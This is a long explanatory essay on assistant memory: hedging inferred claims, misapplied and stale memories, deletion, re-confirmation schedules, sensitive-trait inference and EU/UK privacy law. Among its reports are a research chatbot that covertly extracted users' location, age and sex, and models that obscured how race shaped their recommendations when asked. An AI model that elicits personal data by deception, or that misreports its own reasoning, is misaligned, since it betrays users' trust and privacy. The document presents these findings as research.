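According to *U-Lens* (2026), earlier studies found that expressions of uncertainty can change how much people trust an answer, rely on it and agree with it. But readers can still misread a hedge, for example by taking "probably" to mean 95 percent when the assistant's evidence supports only 60. Stating the evidence, as in "You ordered vegetarian twice", leaves less room for misreading because readers can judge it themselves.

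*U-Lens* points out that readers of long replies still have to work out which uncertain parts matter and what to do about them. In a two-day itinerary with a dozen hedges, a user may not realize that every stop depends on the assumption about the car. The assistant should put that assumption first and leave trivial ones unmarked. A designer can test this by asking people who have read a reply which facts about them the assistant assumed.

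If an assistant hedges everything, readers can't use its hedges to tell which claims are inferred. Suppose a reply contains 100 claims about the user, of which the assistant inferred 25 and the user stated 75. If the assistant hedges 80 percent of the inferred claims and 10 percent of the stated ones, it hedges 20 inferred and 7.5 stated claims on average. About 73 percent of the hedged claims are then inferred, so a hedge is a good sign that the claim needs checking. If it hedges 90 percent of both kinds, only 25 percent of the hedged claims are inferred, the same share as in the whole reply, so a hedge doesn't help the reader decide what to check. Developers who penalize unmarked guesses should therefore also penalize needless hedges, such as "you seem to be a software engineer" to someone who has said so.

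### What products show about a memory's origin

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can identify some of the material behind a reply. Microsoft goes further with Copilot by listing inferences as a separate kind of stored material.

A link to the source doesn't by itself show that a memory is inferred. Suppose the memory "User is vegetarian" links to a chat in which the user asked for a vegetarian recipe. She would still have to compare the memory with her request to see that the assistant had inferred her diet.

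In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) describe a research tool they built that marks inferred claims as inferred. It reads a person's ChatGPT history and lists possible inferences about them. In one illustration, a user asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client some files that night. The tool displays "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", with a confidence of 78 percent and links to the remarks it based the inference on.

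Eighteen regular ChatGPT users reviewed 215 inferences drawn from their own conversations. They reacted with more curiosity than distress, and were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or when they didn't expect the system to know or use it. This suggests that a company can show users its inferences without alarming them, though people willing to share their chat history with researchers may be less wary than most. The study was about how people felt about the inferences, so it doesn't show whether the word "may" or a confidence figure such as 78 percent helped anyone judge them. A percentage could even mislead, since it may be high only because the trait is common.

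A memory page could show the evidence instead of the number. The entry for the vegetarian user might read "Vegetarian: assumed from two orders in May 2026", with links to both orders and buttons to confirm or delete the entry. If she confirms it, the entry would change to "Vegetarian: you confirmed this in June 2026", and the assistant could treat the claim as stated.

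## Using remembered facts: scope, age and correction

Even a fact that the user has confirmed can lead to a guess if the assistant stretches it to a setting, a person or a time that it doesn't cover. Suppose a user has told her assistant that she likes her work emails short and free of small talk, that she loves strong espresso and, in 2025, that she lives in Bristol. In December 2026, the assistant makes three mistakes:

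- Another setting: She wants help with a letter to her grandmother, and the assistant drafts four brisk lines.
- Another person: She and her brother are choosing a present for their parents, and the assistant suggests an espresso machine.
- Another time: She orders groceries, and the assistant enters her Bristol address. She moved to Leeds in the spring.

She said all three things, but she never said that she wants to be brisk with her grandmother, that her parents should get what she would choose for herself, or that she still lives in Bristol. Checking only for a source would not catch these inferences, because each one traces back to her own words.

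Real assistants make such mistakes too. In *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, Grush (2026) describes simulating some investments with a chatbot for fun. Almost six months later, when Grush was planning real investments, the chatbot reported how much one of the imaginary stocks had gained.

### Preferences in the wrong setting

In *PersistBench* (2026), Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues gave 18 models requests along with an average of ten saved memories about the user. In 200 of the 500 cases, some of the memories came from other parts of the user's life and had no bearing on the request. A judge model decided whether they had distorted the reply anyway, and the median model failed 53 percent of these cases. Another 100 cases did call for a memory, so a model couldn't do well overall by ignoring everything. (The remaining 200 tested whether models defer to a user's stored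 beliefs. The median model failed 97.8 percent of them, but deferring to a belief is a different fault from misjudging what the user wants.)

A model's results on one kind of case give little indication of its results on the other:

| Model | Misused an irrelevant memory | Didn't make full use of a relevant one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.0% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.0% | 2% |
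| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91.0% | 12% |

The 53 percent figure comes from a test in which Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure to find combinations of memories and requests that cause models to fail. A model failed a case if any one of its three replies went wrong. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. When the researchers swapped memories between cases at random, failures became 2 to 12 times rarer, so models seem to go wrong mainly when an irrelevant memory has a superficial link to the request.

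One recurring error, similar to the one in the espresso machine example, is applying the user's own traits to someone else in a similar position. In cases likely to prompt this error, models' failure rate averaged 45.1 percent.

People are much better than AI models at ignoring a preference that doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and wants something to help with sleep. In the paper's tests, people ignored an irrelevant preference 86 percent of the time. Four models, the newest of them GPT-5, did so 6 to 38 percent of the time, even though the prompt told them to judge whether the preference applied. When given three to eight irrelevant preferences, people ignored all of them in 75 percent of cases, and no model did so in more than 12 percent. Feng and colleagues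 conclude that more capable models are worse at this, but with a single preference the smallest model had the lowest score.

Part of the problem is what memory systems retrieve before the model starts to write. They usually search for notes that resemble the request, and *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that they return notes even when none is relevant. Without a memory, GPT-4o-mini had no personal details to mention, and it scored 99.9 out of 100 for keeping them out of its answers to unrelated questions. With four different memory systems, it scored between 38.0 and 77.6.

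A stricter search removes useful notes as well as irrelevant ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues raised the required similarity between a note and the request from 0 to 60 percent, misuse of irrelevant notes fell from 50 percent to zero, but failures to use a relevant note rose from 20 to 97 percent. Having another model choose the notes was a better compromise. Misuse fell to 31 percent, and failures to use a relevant note rose only from 19 to 27 percent.

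Sometimes a preference is relevant but the current request outweighs it. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes a user who normally takes the cheapest transport but is now traveling with tired parents and has to consider knee pain. In such cases, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 79 percent of the time when it could read the whole conversation, and followed the old habit 17 percent of the time. When it used the memory product Mem0 instead of the conversation, it was right 28 percent of the time and followed the habit 21 percent of the time. The remaining answers, about half, were wrong in other ways, probably because Mem0 had not passed on details that mattered. A designer therefore has to preserve the details of the current task as well as limit the influence of old preferences.

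General warnings to the model work poorly. When Xiang and colleagues reminded DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only where appropriate, its scores fell by 13 to 21 points on tasks that called for a memory. Asking "Are you sure?" lowered its average scores by 10 to 28 points.

Feng and colleagues had more success with a method that considers why the user phrased the request as she did. For each thing *i* that she might want, the model weighs

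$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$$

where *q* is her request and *m* is what the assistant remembers. The last term is how likely she is to want *i* going by memory alone, and the one before it is how likely she would be to use these words if she did want it.

Suppose the fan of strong rhythms wants a driving beat 80 percent of the time and something calm 20 percent of the time. She mentions falling asleep in 1 percent of her requests for a driving beat and in 20 percent of her requests for calm music. Multiplying gives 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 for a driving beat and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for calm music. When she mentions falling asleep, the chance that she wants calm music is therefore 0.04 / (0.008 + 0.04), or about 83 percent. Feng and colleagues report that their method improved accuracy by about 35 percent and fixed nearly 80 percent of the bad cases they collected from a commercial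 assistant.

Recording the context of a preference can help the model apply it in the right situations. "User likes short messages" could apply to anyone the user writes to, while "For work emails, user asked in June 2025 for short messages without small talk" gives the model a reason to write differently to the user's grandmother.

### Facts that have expired

People seldom announce that something they once said is out of date. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without contradicting it. In their opening example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions months later that they have broken a leg playing basketball. The researchers tested each scenario in three ways, which for the cyclist would be:

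1. A direct question: Does the user still commute by bike?
2. A request that assumes the old fact: Since the user rides every day, can you create a maintenance plan?
3. An ordinary request: Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?

These are the percentages of acceptable replies, averaged over the two types of scenario in the test:

| System | Direct question | Request assuming the old fact | Ordinary request | Overall |
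|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

Gemini usually identified a fact as expired when asked about it, but seldom pointed this out when a request assumed the fact was still true. These models date from early 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

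The two types of scenario differ in how much reasoning they require. In the easier type, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for an apartment in Portland. Gemini correctly answered 92 percent of the direct questions about these scenarios. In the harder type, a change in one part of the user's life affects another, as with the leg and the commute, and Gemini scored 69 percent.

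Some of the expected conclusions are guesses. In one scenario, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a long spell of dry heat. Chao and colleagues treat this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be spending a month with relatives in Arizona. The scorpion is a good reason to stop relying on the remembered location, but it doesn't establish where the user lives now, so the assistant should ask.

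Memory systems often keep the old fact alongside the new one. When a new remark arrived, the LightMem system found the matching old note in 60.5 percent of cases, but marked only 3.3 percent of those notes as needing an update. Keeping both facts makes errors more likely. In Xiang and colleagues' tests of changed preferences, Qwen3-8B answered correctly 53 percent of the time when Mem0 retrieved only the new preference and 26 percent when it retrieved both. *P-ContextBench* (2026) reports that models often detect an update but miss some of its consequences.

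As soon as new information arrives, CUPMEM, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, looks for old notes that the change might affect, including notes on other subjects. It then decides whether to keep each note, replace it, mark it as stale or mark the current value as unknown. After that, the model may treat only the active notes as current. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent, but on ordinary requests GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM still did far worse than Gemini without it. The "unknown" mark is especially useful because it lets the system stop treating Portland as current without guessing Arizona.

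A stale note can still answer questions about the past. The grading rules in *PACMI* (2026) allow a reply to use an outdated memory as history, but count it as an error to present the memory as current. If the user who moved to Leeds asks where she was living when she bought her sofa, the assistant needs the old note about Bristol.

A study from December 2026 found that models can understand a change and still not act on it. Barlark's *Your Assistant Remembers Everything You Said and Believes None of What Happened* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, reports that nine models followed nearly every preference change that a user stated outright. When an event only implied the change, the models followed it in 2.2 to 13.3 percent of cases, compared with 93.3 percent for people. The models scored below chance, which means they favored the old preference. Models whose written reasoning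 correctly explained what the event meant were no more likely to act on it.

Presenting the exchange as an ordinary conversation instead of an evaluation raised accuracy by 52 points. Test scores may therefore be a poor guide to how often an assistant misses such changes in real use. The conversational version also produced the opposite error, in which models overrode preferences that users had explicitly stated. For example, an assistant might suggest steak to a user who has said they are vegetarian because they mention going to a barbecue. Barlark's site carries a warning that it may occasionally be wrong, and the summary doesn't describe the test items, so the exact figures need some caution.

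### Why deleting a note may not be enough

Suppose the user tells her assistant to forget that she lives in Bristol, and it deletes the note. Bristol could still find its way into a later reply through:

- the old conversation in which she mentioned it, if the assistant can search past chats
- a summary of her chats that the assistant wrote before the deletion
- another note that depends on the first, such as "User likes restaurants in Clifton", a Bristol neighborhood
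- delivery receipts in a mailbox she has connected

If the assistant processes the old conversation again, it may even save the same note a second time.

The main assistants differ in how much of what they remember the user can see and change. According to Grush, ChatGPT users can open a list of saved memories in the personalization settings and delete them one by one or all at once, or they can tell ChatGPT to forget something. But ChatGPT can also draw on past chats, so it may still use Bristol after the user has emptied the list.

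In Claude, she can edit the entry to replace Bristol with Leeds instead of just deleting it, though a search of past chats could still turn up Bristol. Gemini used to have a clear list of memories, but Grush reports that an activity log has largely replaced it. Errors are hard to find in a log because the user has to work out which of many exchanges caused them.

Stating the new fact may not remove the old one either. Grush reports that an assistant given a new editing rule may switch back and forth between that rule and the old one. A user can reduce the risk by mentioning both facts: "I've moved from Bristol to Leeds, so don't use the Bristol address."

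A memory system can store that correction instead of just deleting the note. *Reglos* (2026) describes a memory that only adds entries and records how preferences change and what the user has asked it to forget. The program can then tell the model which of two conflicting preferences is current and which facts it must not use. If Bristol turns up again in an old chat, the program can use the stored correction to block it.

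The drawback is that the system has to keep a record of what the user wanted it to forget. She may not mind this for an old address, but she may want every trace of a diagnosis removed. The program then has to delete the fact from chats and summaries too, along with any notes that depend on it. It can do this only if each note links to its evidence. Designers need to offer both keeping a record and full deletion, partly because some privacy laws give people a right to have wrong data corrected.

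To check whether a correction to a user's address has worked, a designer should start a new conversation and ask the assistant to order groceries. Asking "Where do I live?" is a weaker test, because models in STALE often answered direct questions correctly but still acted on the old fact.

### When to ask again

Models often miss signs that a fact has changed, so something else needs to trigger a check of old facts. Access to search is not enough. *BlindToChange* (2026) tested agents on facts about the world, including tasks that depended on knowing that someone had died. In 13 of 15 setups, the agent had run no relevant search in at least 75 percent of the failures on those tasks. A program that compares the date on a note with today's date can trigger the check without relying on the model to notice that the fact may be out of date.

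How long a fact stays usable depends on how often facts of its kind change and how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose a fact was certain when the user last confirmed it, and facts of this kind change at a steady rate of *r* per year. After *t* years, the probability that it still holds is

$$p = e^{-rt}$$

Under the cost rule, asking beats silently using the fact once (1 − *p*)*W* is greater than *Q*, where *W* is again the cost of an error and *Q* the cost of a question. Solving for *t* gives the age at which the assistant should ask again:

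$$t = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\frac{W}{W-Q}$$

When an error costs much more than a question, this is close to *Q*/(*rW*), so doubling either the rate of change or the cost of an error halves the wait. If an error costs no more than a question, asking is never worthwhile. Here are some examples with *Q* = 1 and invented values for the rest:

| Fact and use | Rate of change per year | Cost of an error | Ask again after |
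|---|---|---|---|
| Home city, for a weather forecast | 0.1 | 2 | 7 years |
| Usual coffee, for an order | 0.3 | 2 | 2 years |
| Home address, for a delivery | 0.1 | 20 | 6 months |
| No drug allergies, for a clinic's form | 0.01 | 1,000 | 5 weeks |
| Date of birth, for any form | 0 | Any | Never |

The first and third rows show why a memory shouldn't have a single expiry date. The assistant can keep using Bristol for weather forecasts long after it should have stopped sending groceries there. In practice, a designer would sort facts into a few groups by how quickly they change. The designer would also have the assistant confirm allergies every time it fills in a medical form.

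Any sign of change should override the schedule. If the user confirmed her Bristol address last week and today mentions setting up the electricity in Leeds, the assistant should ask before the next delivery.

New evidence can also confirm a remembered preference, so that the assistant doesn't need to ask about it. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests through the activity of real users. In 77 percent of cases the user kept returning to the subject, and in 13 percent the interest faded. The assistant can treat a taste as newly confirmed each time the user shows it, and it should give less weight to one that she hasn't shown for a while. The sample contains only interests that lasted long enough to trace, so preferences in general are probably less stable.

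New evidence about a remembered fact has to come from choices the assistant didn't use that fact to narrow. If an assistant offers only vegetarian restaurants because of an old note, and the user picks one, her choice is almost no evidence of whether she is still a vegetarian.

When the assistant asks about a remembered fact and the user confirms or corrects it, the assistant should save her answer with the new date, so that the wait before asking again restarts then.

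## Sensitive traits and the law on inferred personal data

An assistant can ask a user whether she still lives in Bristol without upsetting her. Asking whether she is pregnant is riskier, because the question reveals to her, and to anyone who can see her screen, that the assistant has drawn a conclusion about her body. For traits such as health, religion and sexual orientation, a correct inference can harm the user as much as a wrong one, and European law restricts both kinds of inference.

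### Why a correct guess can wrong someone

*How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012), a New York Times article, describes how the American retailer Target learned to predict pregnancy from shopping. Its statisticians studied what women on the store's baby registry had bought, such as unscented lotion and mineral supplements, and used about 25 products to give other shoppers a pregnancy score. According to a store employee, a father complained that Target was sending his teenage daughter coupons for cribs, then apologized after learning that she was pregnant.

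Target's guess harmed the daughter because it was right. She lost the chance to decide when her father would find out she was pregnant and who would tell him. Target later mixed its baby coupons with offers for products such as lawn mowers so that women wouldn't notice what it had inferred. This made the mailings less alarming, but customers who didn't notice the inference had no reason to object to it.

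Nissenbaum (2004) argues in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that such cases go wrong because information should flow as people expect in the setting where it arose, and it does not. Later versions of the theory describe a flow by the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information and the terms on which it is shared. A woman who tells her doctor that she is pregnant expects the doctor to tell the midwife but not her employer. The fact is the same in both cases and was never strictly secret, but only the first flow fits the setting.

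Suppose a user asks an assistant for alcohol-free cocktails, then which soft cheeses are pasteurized, then what helps with nausea in the morning. Answering with pregnancy in mind is appropriate here, since she would want to know if a cheese was risky. But if the assistant saves "User is pregnant" and later drafts an email telling her manager that she'll miss a trip because of the pregnancy, the email would disclose something she never agreed to share with her manager. She never told the assistant she was pregnant either, because the assistant inferred it from her questions.

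Monteiro and colleagues found much the same pattern when they showed 18 ChatGPT users inferences drawn from their own chats. Participants, even those who worried a lot about privacy, were generally comfortable with the assistant's company making and using inferences about them. They were less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps using the same inferences. Most found at least one inference that bothered them. Some wanted it corrected or removed, while others accepted an accurate inference as long as they could restrict who used it.

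Many sensitive guesses will also be wrong. Suppose 3 percent of an assistant's female users are pregnant, and the assistant flags 80 percent of them as pregnant, along with 5 percent of the others. Among 1,000 women, it would flag 24 who are pregnant and about 49 who aren't. Only about a third of its guesses would be right, and the wrong ones could easily include a woman who has just had a miscarriage.

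### How much a model can infer from ordinary text

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large test of how well language models infer personal traits from what people write. It tested nine models on eight traits, using 5,814 comments from 520 public Reddit profiles. In one example, modeled on the real comments, someone complained about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

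GPT-4 did best, with 85.5 percent of its first guesses correct. Its accuracy varied by trait:

| Trait | First guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

These figures measure agreement with the researchers, who read the profiles and labeled the traits themselves. They took comments from forums likely to contain personal details and kept only the labels they were at least quite certain of, which left 1,066 out of a possible 4,160 (520 profiles times eight traits). GPT-4 was therefore very good at finding a trait when a careful reader could find it too. The figures don't show how often it would be right about the other three-quarters of the traits, where an assistant would be most likely to fall back on a stereotype.

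Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes places, names, ages, dates and similar details. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55 percent of the time, because slang and mentions of local habits remained. Deletion lowered accuracy by 41 points for the traits that people had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 points for the hardest.

The researchers also built a chatbot that made friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn the user's location, age and sex. Models also played the users, with instructions not to reveal these facts. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guesses were right 59.2 percent of the time. An honest assistant can learn as much by accident if it asks unnecessary questions, so designers who follow the advice to ask instead of guess should also limit the questions to what the task requires.

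GPT-4 is now an old model, and later work has shifted from whether models can infer traits to who might exploit that ability. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) adapts the prompt that Staab and colleagues used, which calls for the top three guesses at a trait, with no option to decline. Such a prompt suits a study of attackers, who lose little by guessing wrong, but it would be a bad template for an assistant's own instructions.

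*InferPriv* (2026) examines what an assistant reveals about a user when it writes on their behalf. A second model reads only the outgoing message and names up to three private traits the user might have, leaving blanks where it has no real guess. Needing a lift or a particular meal doesn't count as a private trait. But a message asking a host for no wine, no soft cheese and a seat near the bathroom could let a reader infer that the user is pregnant, even though it would pass a check that looks only for the word "pregnant".

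Users cannot easily guard against such inferences. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which people had trouble predicting what a model could infer from their text.

### Assistants that adapt to a presumed identity

A model can act on a guess about someone's identity without stating it. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) asked several popular chatbots for recommendations while revealing, either openly or through indirect cues, that the user belonged to one of four American racial groups. The chatbots gave racially stereotyped recommendations in both cases.

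The two cases call for different behavior. A user who mentions her background while asking for recommendations may well want it taken into account, though she may not want stereotyped suggestions. If her phrasing only suggests a background, she hasn't asked the assistant to consider it. When Kantharuban and colleagues asked the models about the influence of race, the replies obscured it, so a user couldn't have found out by asking. The effect was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the p-value doesn't measure its size.

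*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), by Neplenbroek and colleagues, studied how models infer users' traits over whole conversations. The researchers wrote conversations containing stereotypical cues, then tested for assumptions by asking the models questions about the user and by training linear probes, simple classifiers that read a trait from a model's internal activity. The models inferred demographic traits from the cues. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user explicitly identified with a different group.

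That last result is the most worrying for a designer, because what users said about their identity didn't reliably override a stereotype. Using the probe to push the model's internal activity toward the stated identity reduced the problem, but this requires access to the model's internals. Developers without that access can at least keep the user's statement in the prompt and check whether it changes the replies. The stereotypes that MirageBench counted were visible in the text, but a stereotype that shapes a list of recommendations is hard to spot without another list for comparison.

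### Whether a belief can wrong someone by itself

Philosophers disagree about whether an inference can wrong a person before anyone acts on it. *Doxastic Wronging* (Basu and Schroeder, 2019) describes a recovering alcoholic, eight months sober, who turns down every drink at a reception. Another guest spills wine on his sleeve, and when he gets home his spouse smells it and concludes that he has been drinking. She has reasonable evidence and has said nothing, but Basu and Schroeder think she has still wronged him and owes him an apology for what she believed.

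Basu develops the argument in *What We Epistemically Owe to Each Other* (2019) and other papers. People care what others think of them as well as how others treat them, and in relationships they have expectations about both. Someone who predicts a person's conduct from group statistics, as one would predict the weather, fails to relate to them as a person. On this view, the belief itself is the failure, even if the statistics are accurate and the believer never voices it.

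One reply is that the evidence doesn't adequately support the bad beliefs in such examples. Gardiner argues in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018) that ordinary standards of evidence can explain what is wrong with racist beliefs, without an added moral test. Enoch and Spectre go further in *There Is No Such Thing as Doxastic Wrongdoing* and deny that beliefs wrong people at all. If they are right, the spouse does nothing wrong until she acts on her belief, for example by accusing him, searching his coat or telling his mother.

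The replies are quite persuasive in the wine case. It is hard to see what else the spouse should have concluded, and a duty not to notice the smell would also stop her from helping if he had relapsed. Basu's view is more persuasive when the evidence is only about a group, but Gardiner's explanation also works in those cases.

The dispute matters less for an assistant because saving a note is an act, whether or not the model has beliefs, and a company chose to build a system that does it. Both sides can therefore object to a memory that records a stereotype. They still disagree about a private inference that is well supported, securely stored and never used. On Basu's view, the user may have a complaint about that inference even if nothing leaks. Enoch and Spectre's view gives her no complaint about the inference itself, although a leak could still harm her.

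### When safe advice needs a sensitive inference

An assistant that refused to draw any sensitive inference would sometimes put people in danger. Moore, Grabb and colleagues tested chatbots with a message from someone who had just lost their job and wanted to know which New York bridges are taller than 25 meters (*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, 2025). Some chatbots listed bridges. The message doesn't state an intention to die, but a person reading it would worry that the sender might be suicidal.

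The assistant can say it is sorry about the job, hold back the list and ask whether the user is thinking of hurting themselves, without deciding that they are suicidal. If the user is a photographer, the question will have caused a moment's awkwardness.

Age raises the same issue for millions of users. OpenAI explains in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that ChatGPT estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and what times of day it is active. If the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the settings for teenagers, and an adult can restore full access by proving their age.

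The cost rule shows why weak evidence can be enough here. Let *m* be the probability that the user is a minor. Suppose treating a minor as an adult costs 50 units and making an adult prove their age costs 2. The protective settings are better when

$$50m > 2(1-m)$$

which holds for any *m* above 1/26, or about 4 percent. A user right at that threshold is an adult 25 times out of 26. So the evidence can justify the settings and still be far too weak for the assistant to say "you're a child" or save it as a fact.

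In both cases the assistant uses the inference for one protective purpose, and the user can easily undo the result. Neither case justifies a company keeping "possibly suicidal" in a profile that later shapes job advice or advertising.

### When European law treats an inference as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017) concerned a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam and wanted to see his script. The Court of Justice of the EU held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data. "Any information" includes opinions and assessments, provided they relate to the person through their content, purpose or effect.

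An inferred claim in an assistant's memory easily fits that description, because it is about the user and the assistant keeps it to treat her differently from other users. If Alex Chen were a real person with an account, even the note that Alex's apartment is modern would be Alex's personal data.

The reasoning behind an inference is less clearly personal data than the inference itself. In *YS and Others* (C-141/12, 2014), the Court held that the facts about an applicant in an immigration file were personal data but the official's legal analysis was not. In *Nowak*, the Court took a broader view of assessments but did not overrule *YS*. A user who asks for everything an assistant has inferred about her should therefore get the conclusions, but may not get all the reasoning behind them.

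Meyerdierks and Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026), argue that a false statement made up by a model counts as personal data only if it appears factual rather than fictional. By that test, an invented date of birth given in answer to a direct question would be personal data, but a bedtime story in which the user commands a pirate ship would not.

### The duty of accuracy and the complaints about ChatGPT

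Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. A company must take every reasonable step to erase or correct data that is inaccurate for the purpose it serves. Under *Nowak*, a candidate can't use the right to correction to fix his wrong answers after an exam, because the script's purpose is to show what he knew on the day. The data would be inaccurate if someone had swapped his script with another candidate's.

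The wording of a note can decide whether it is accurate. If the user isn't pregnant, "User is pregnant" is false, but "Assistant inferred in May 2026 that user may be pregnant, from questions about cheese and nausea" is a true record of a wrong guess. The law judges accuracy by the purpose the data is used for, so the better wording won't protect a company that then treats the note as fact.

The privacy group noyb has tested the duty twice against OpenAI. The first case concerned the date of birth of noyb's founder, Max Schrems. ChatGPT repeatedly gave wrong dates instead of saying that it didn't know, according to The Star's *ChatGPT faces Austria complaint for ‘uncorrectable errors’* (2024). When Schrems asked OpenAI to stop this, the company told him it was impossible. OpenAI also didn't disclose where the false date came from, according to Fortune (2024). noyb complained to the Austrian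 regulator in April 2024. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment, and was still pending in late 2025 (noyb, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*).

In the second case, a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* reports that the reply also correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his hometown. These details identified Holmen and made the false claims easier to believe. noyb filed the complaint in Norway in March 2025 and wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. Meyerdierks and Jansen report that the Irish regulator took over this case too and was still handling it in October 2026.

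Both complaints concern facts that the model generated afresh, which a company can't look up and delete. A saved memory is much easier to correct. The company stores it as text, can find it by account and already lets users edit it, so it could hardly argue that correction is impossible.

### Correction, objection and sensitive categories

Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected and incomplete data completed. If a user disputes a note an assistant has stored about them, Article 18 lets them require the company to set the note aside while it checks whether the note is accurate.

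Article 21 lets a user object to the use of her data even if the data is accurate, but only under some of the legal bases a company can rely on. If the company relies on its "legitimate interests", a basis that requires no consent, it must stop when she objects on grounds relating to her situation, unless it has compelling reasons to continue. If she objects to direct marketing, it must always stop using the data for that purpose. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it. If it argues that personalization is part of the contract, Article 21 doesn't apply.

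Article 9 is stricter. Unless an exception applies, it prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, and some genetic and biometric data. Age, sex and income are not on the list. For a consumer assistant, the most likely exception is the user's explicit consent. Another exception covers protecting someone's life, but only when the person can't give consent, so it is a poor fit for the user asking about bridges.

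Three judgments show how the prohibition applies to inferences:

- In C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian ethics law required an official to publish a declaration that named his spouse or partner. The Court held that the name was sensitive data, because a reader could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it.
- In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), the Court held that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it.
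- In *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23, 2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take the medicine.

Together these judgments make it hard for a company to defend a note about a user's pregnancy as only a guess. They may also be too broad. If data is sensitive whenever someone could deduce a sensitive trait from it, a question about soft cheese might be health data because it could suggest pregnancy, and so might much of a user's chat history. A company can't sensibly treat every recipe as health data. The case for applying Article 9 is much clearer once the assistant has inferred the trait and recorded it.

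The EU's AI Act also bans systems that use biometric data to sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation. The ban doesn't cover inferences from text, but it could apply to an assistant that processes its user's face or voice.

### The amendments of 2026

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data. EU governments rejected it in the negotiating position they agreed on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks on a final text could begin only after the European Parliament settled its own position, which it had not yet done (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The rules described above therefore still applied.

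Two of the remaining proposals could affect inferred claims. The first would let companies rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. noyb calls this a "digital expropriation", because companies would no longer have to show in each case that their interests outweigh the user's. The Council's text mentions the right to object, but noyb points out that this right would apply anyway. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the EU's data protection authorities saw no need for the clause and wanted more transparency and a clear right to object if it stayed.

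The second would create an exception for sensitive data. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes it as covering data that ends up in AI training sets, such as a stranger's diagnosis in a scraped forum post. But Latvia's comments, which the Council of the EU circulated in March 2026, refer to both developing and operating an AI system, and a company might argue that keeping a memory is part of operating one. The data protection authorities had asked for clarification of the scope, and a designer shouldn't count on the broader reading.

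Parliament voted 423 to 57 for a separate package amending the AI Act, according to Digital Policy Alert, and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council gave final approval in June. The package includes a legal basis for processing sensitive data to detect bias. A developer could use that basis to test whether an assistant gives worse advice to users of one religion, but not to personalize its advice by religion.

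### Britain and California

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, and its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has written practical guidance on recording inferences. Under its guidance on accuracy, an opinion isn't inaccurate just because the person it describes disagrees with it or it later proves wrong. The record must make clear that it is an opinion and, where appropriate, whose. If the opinion turns out to be based on inaccurate data, the record should show that too.

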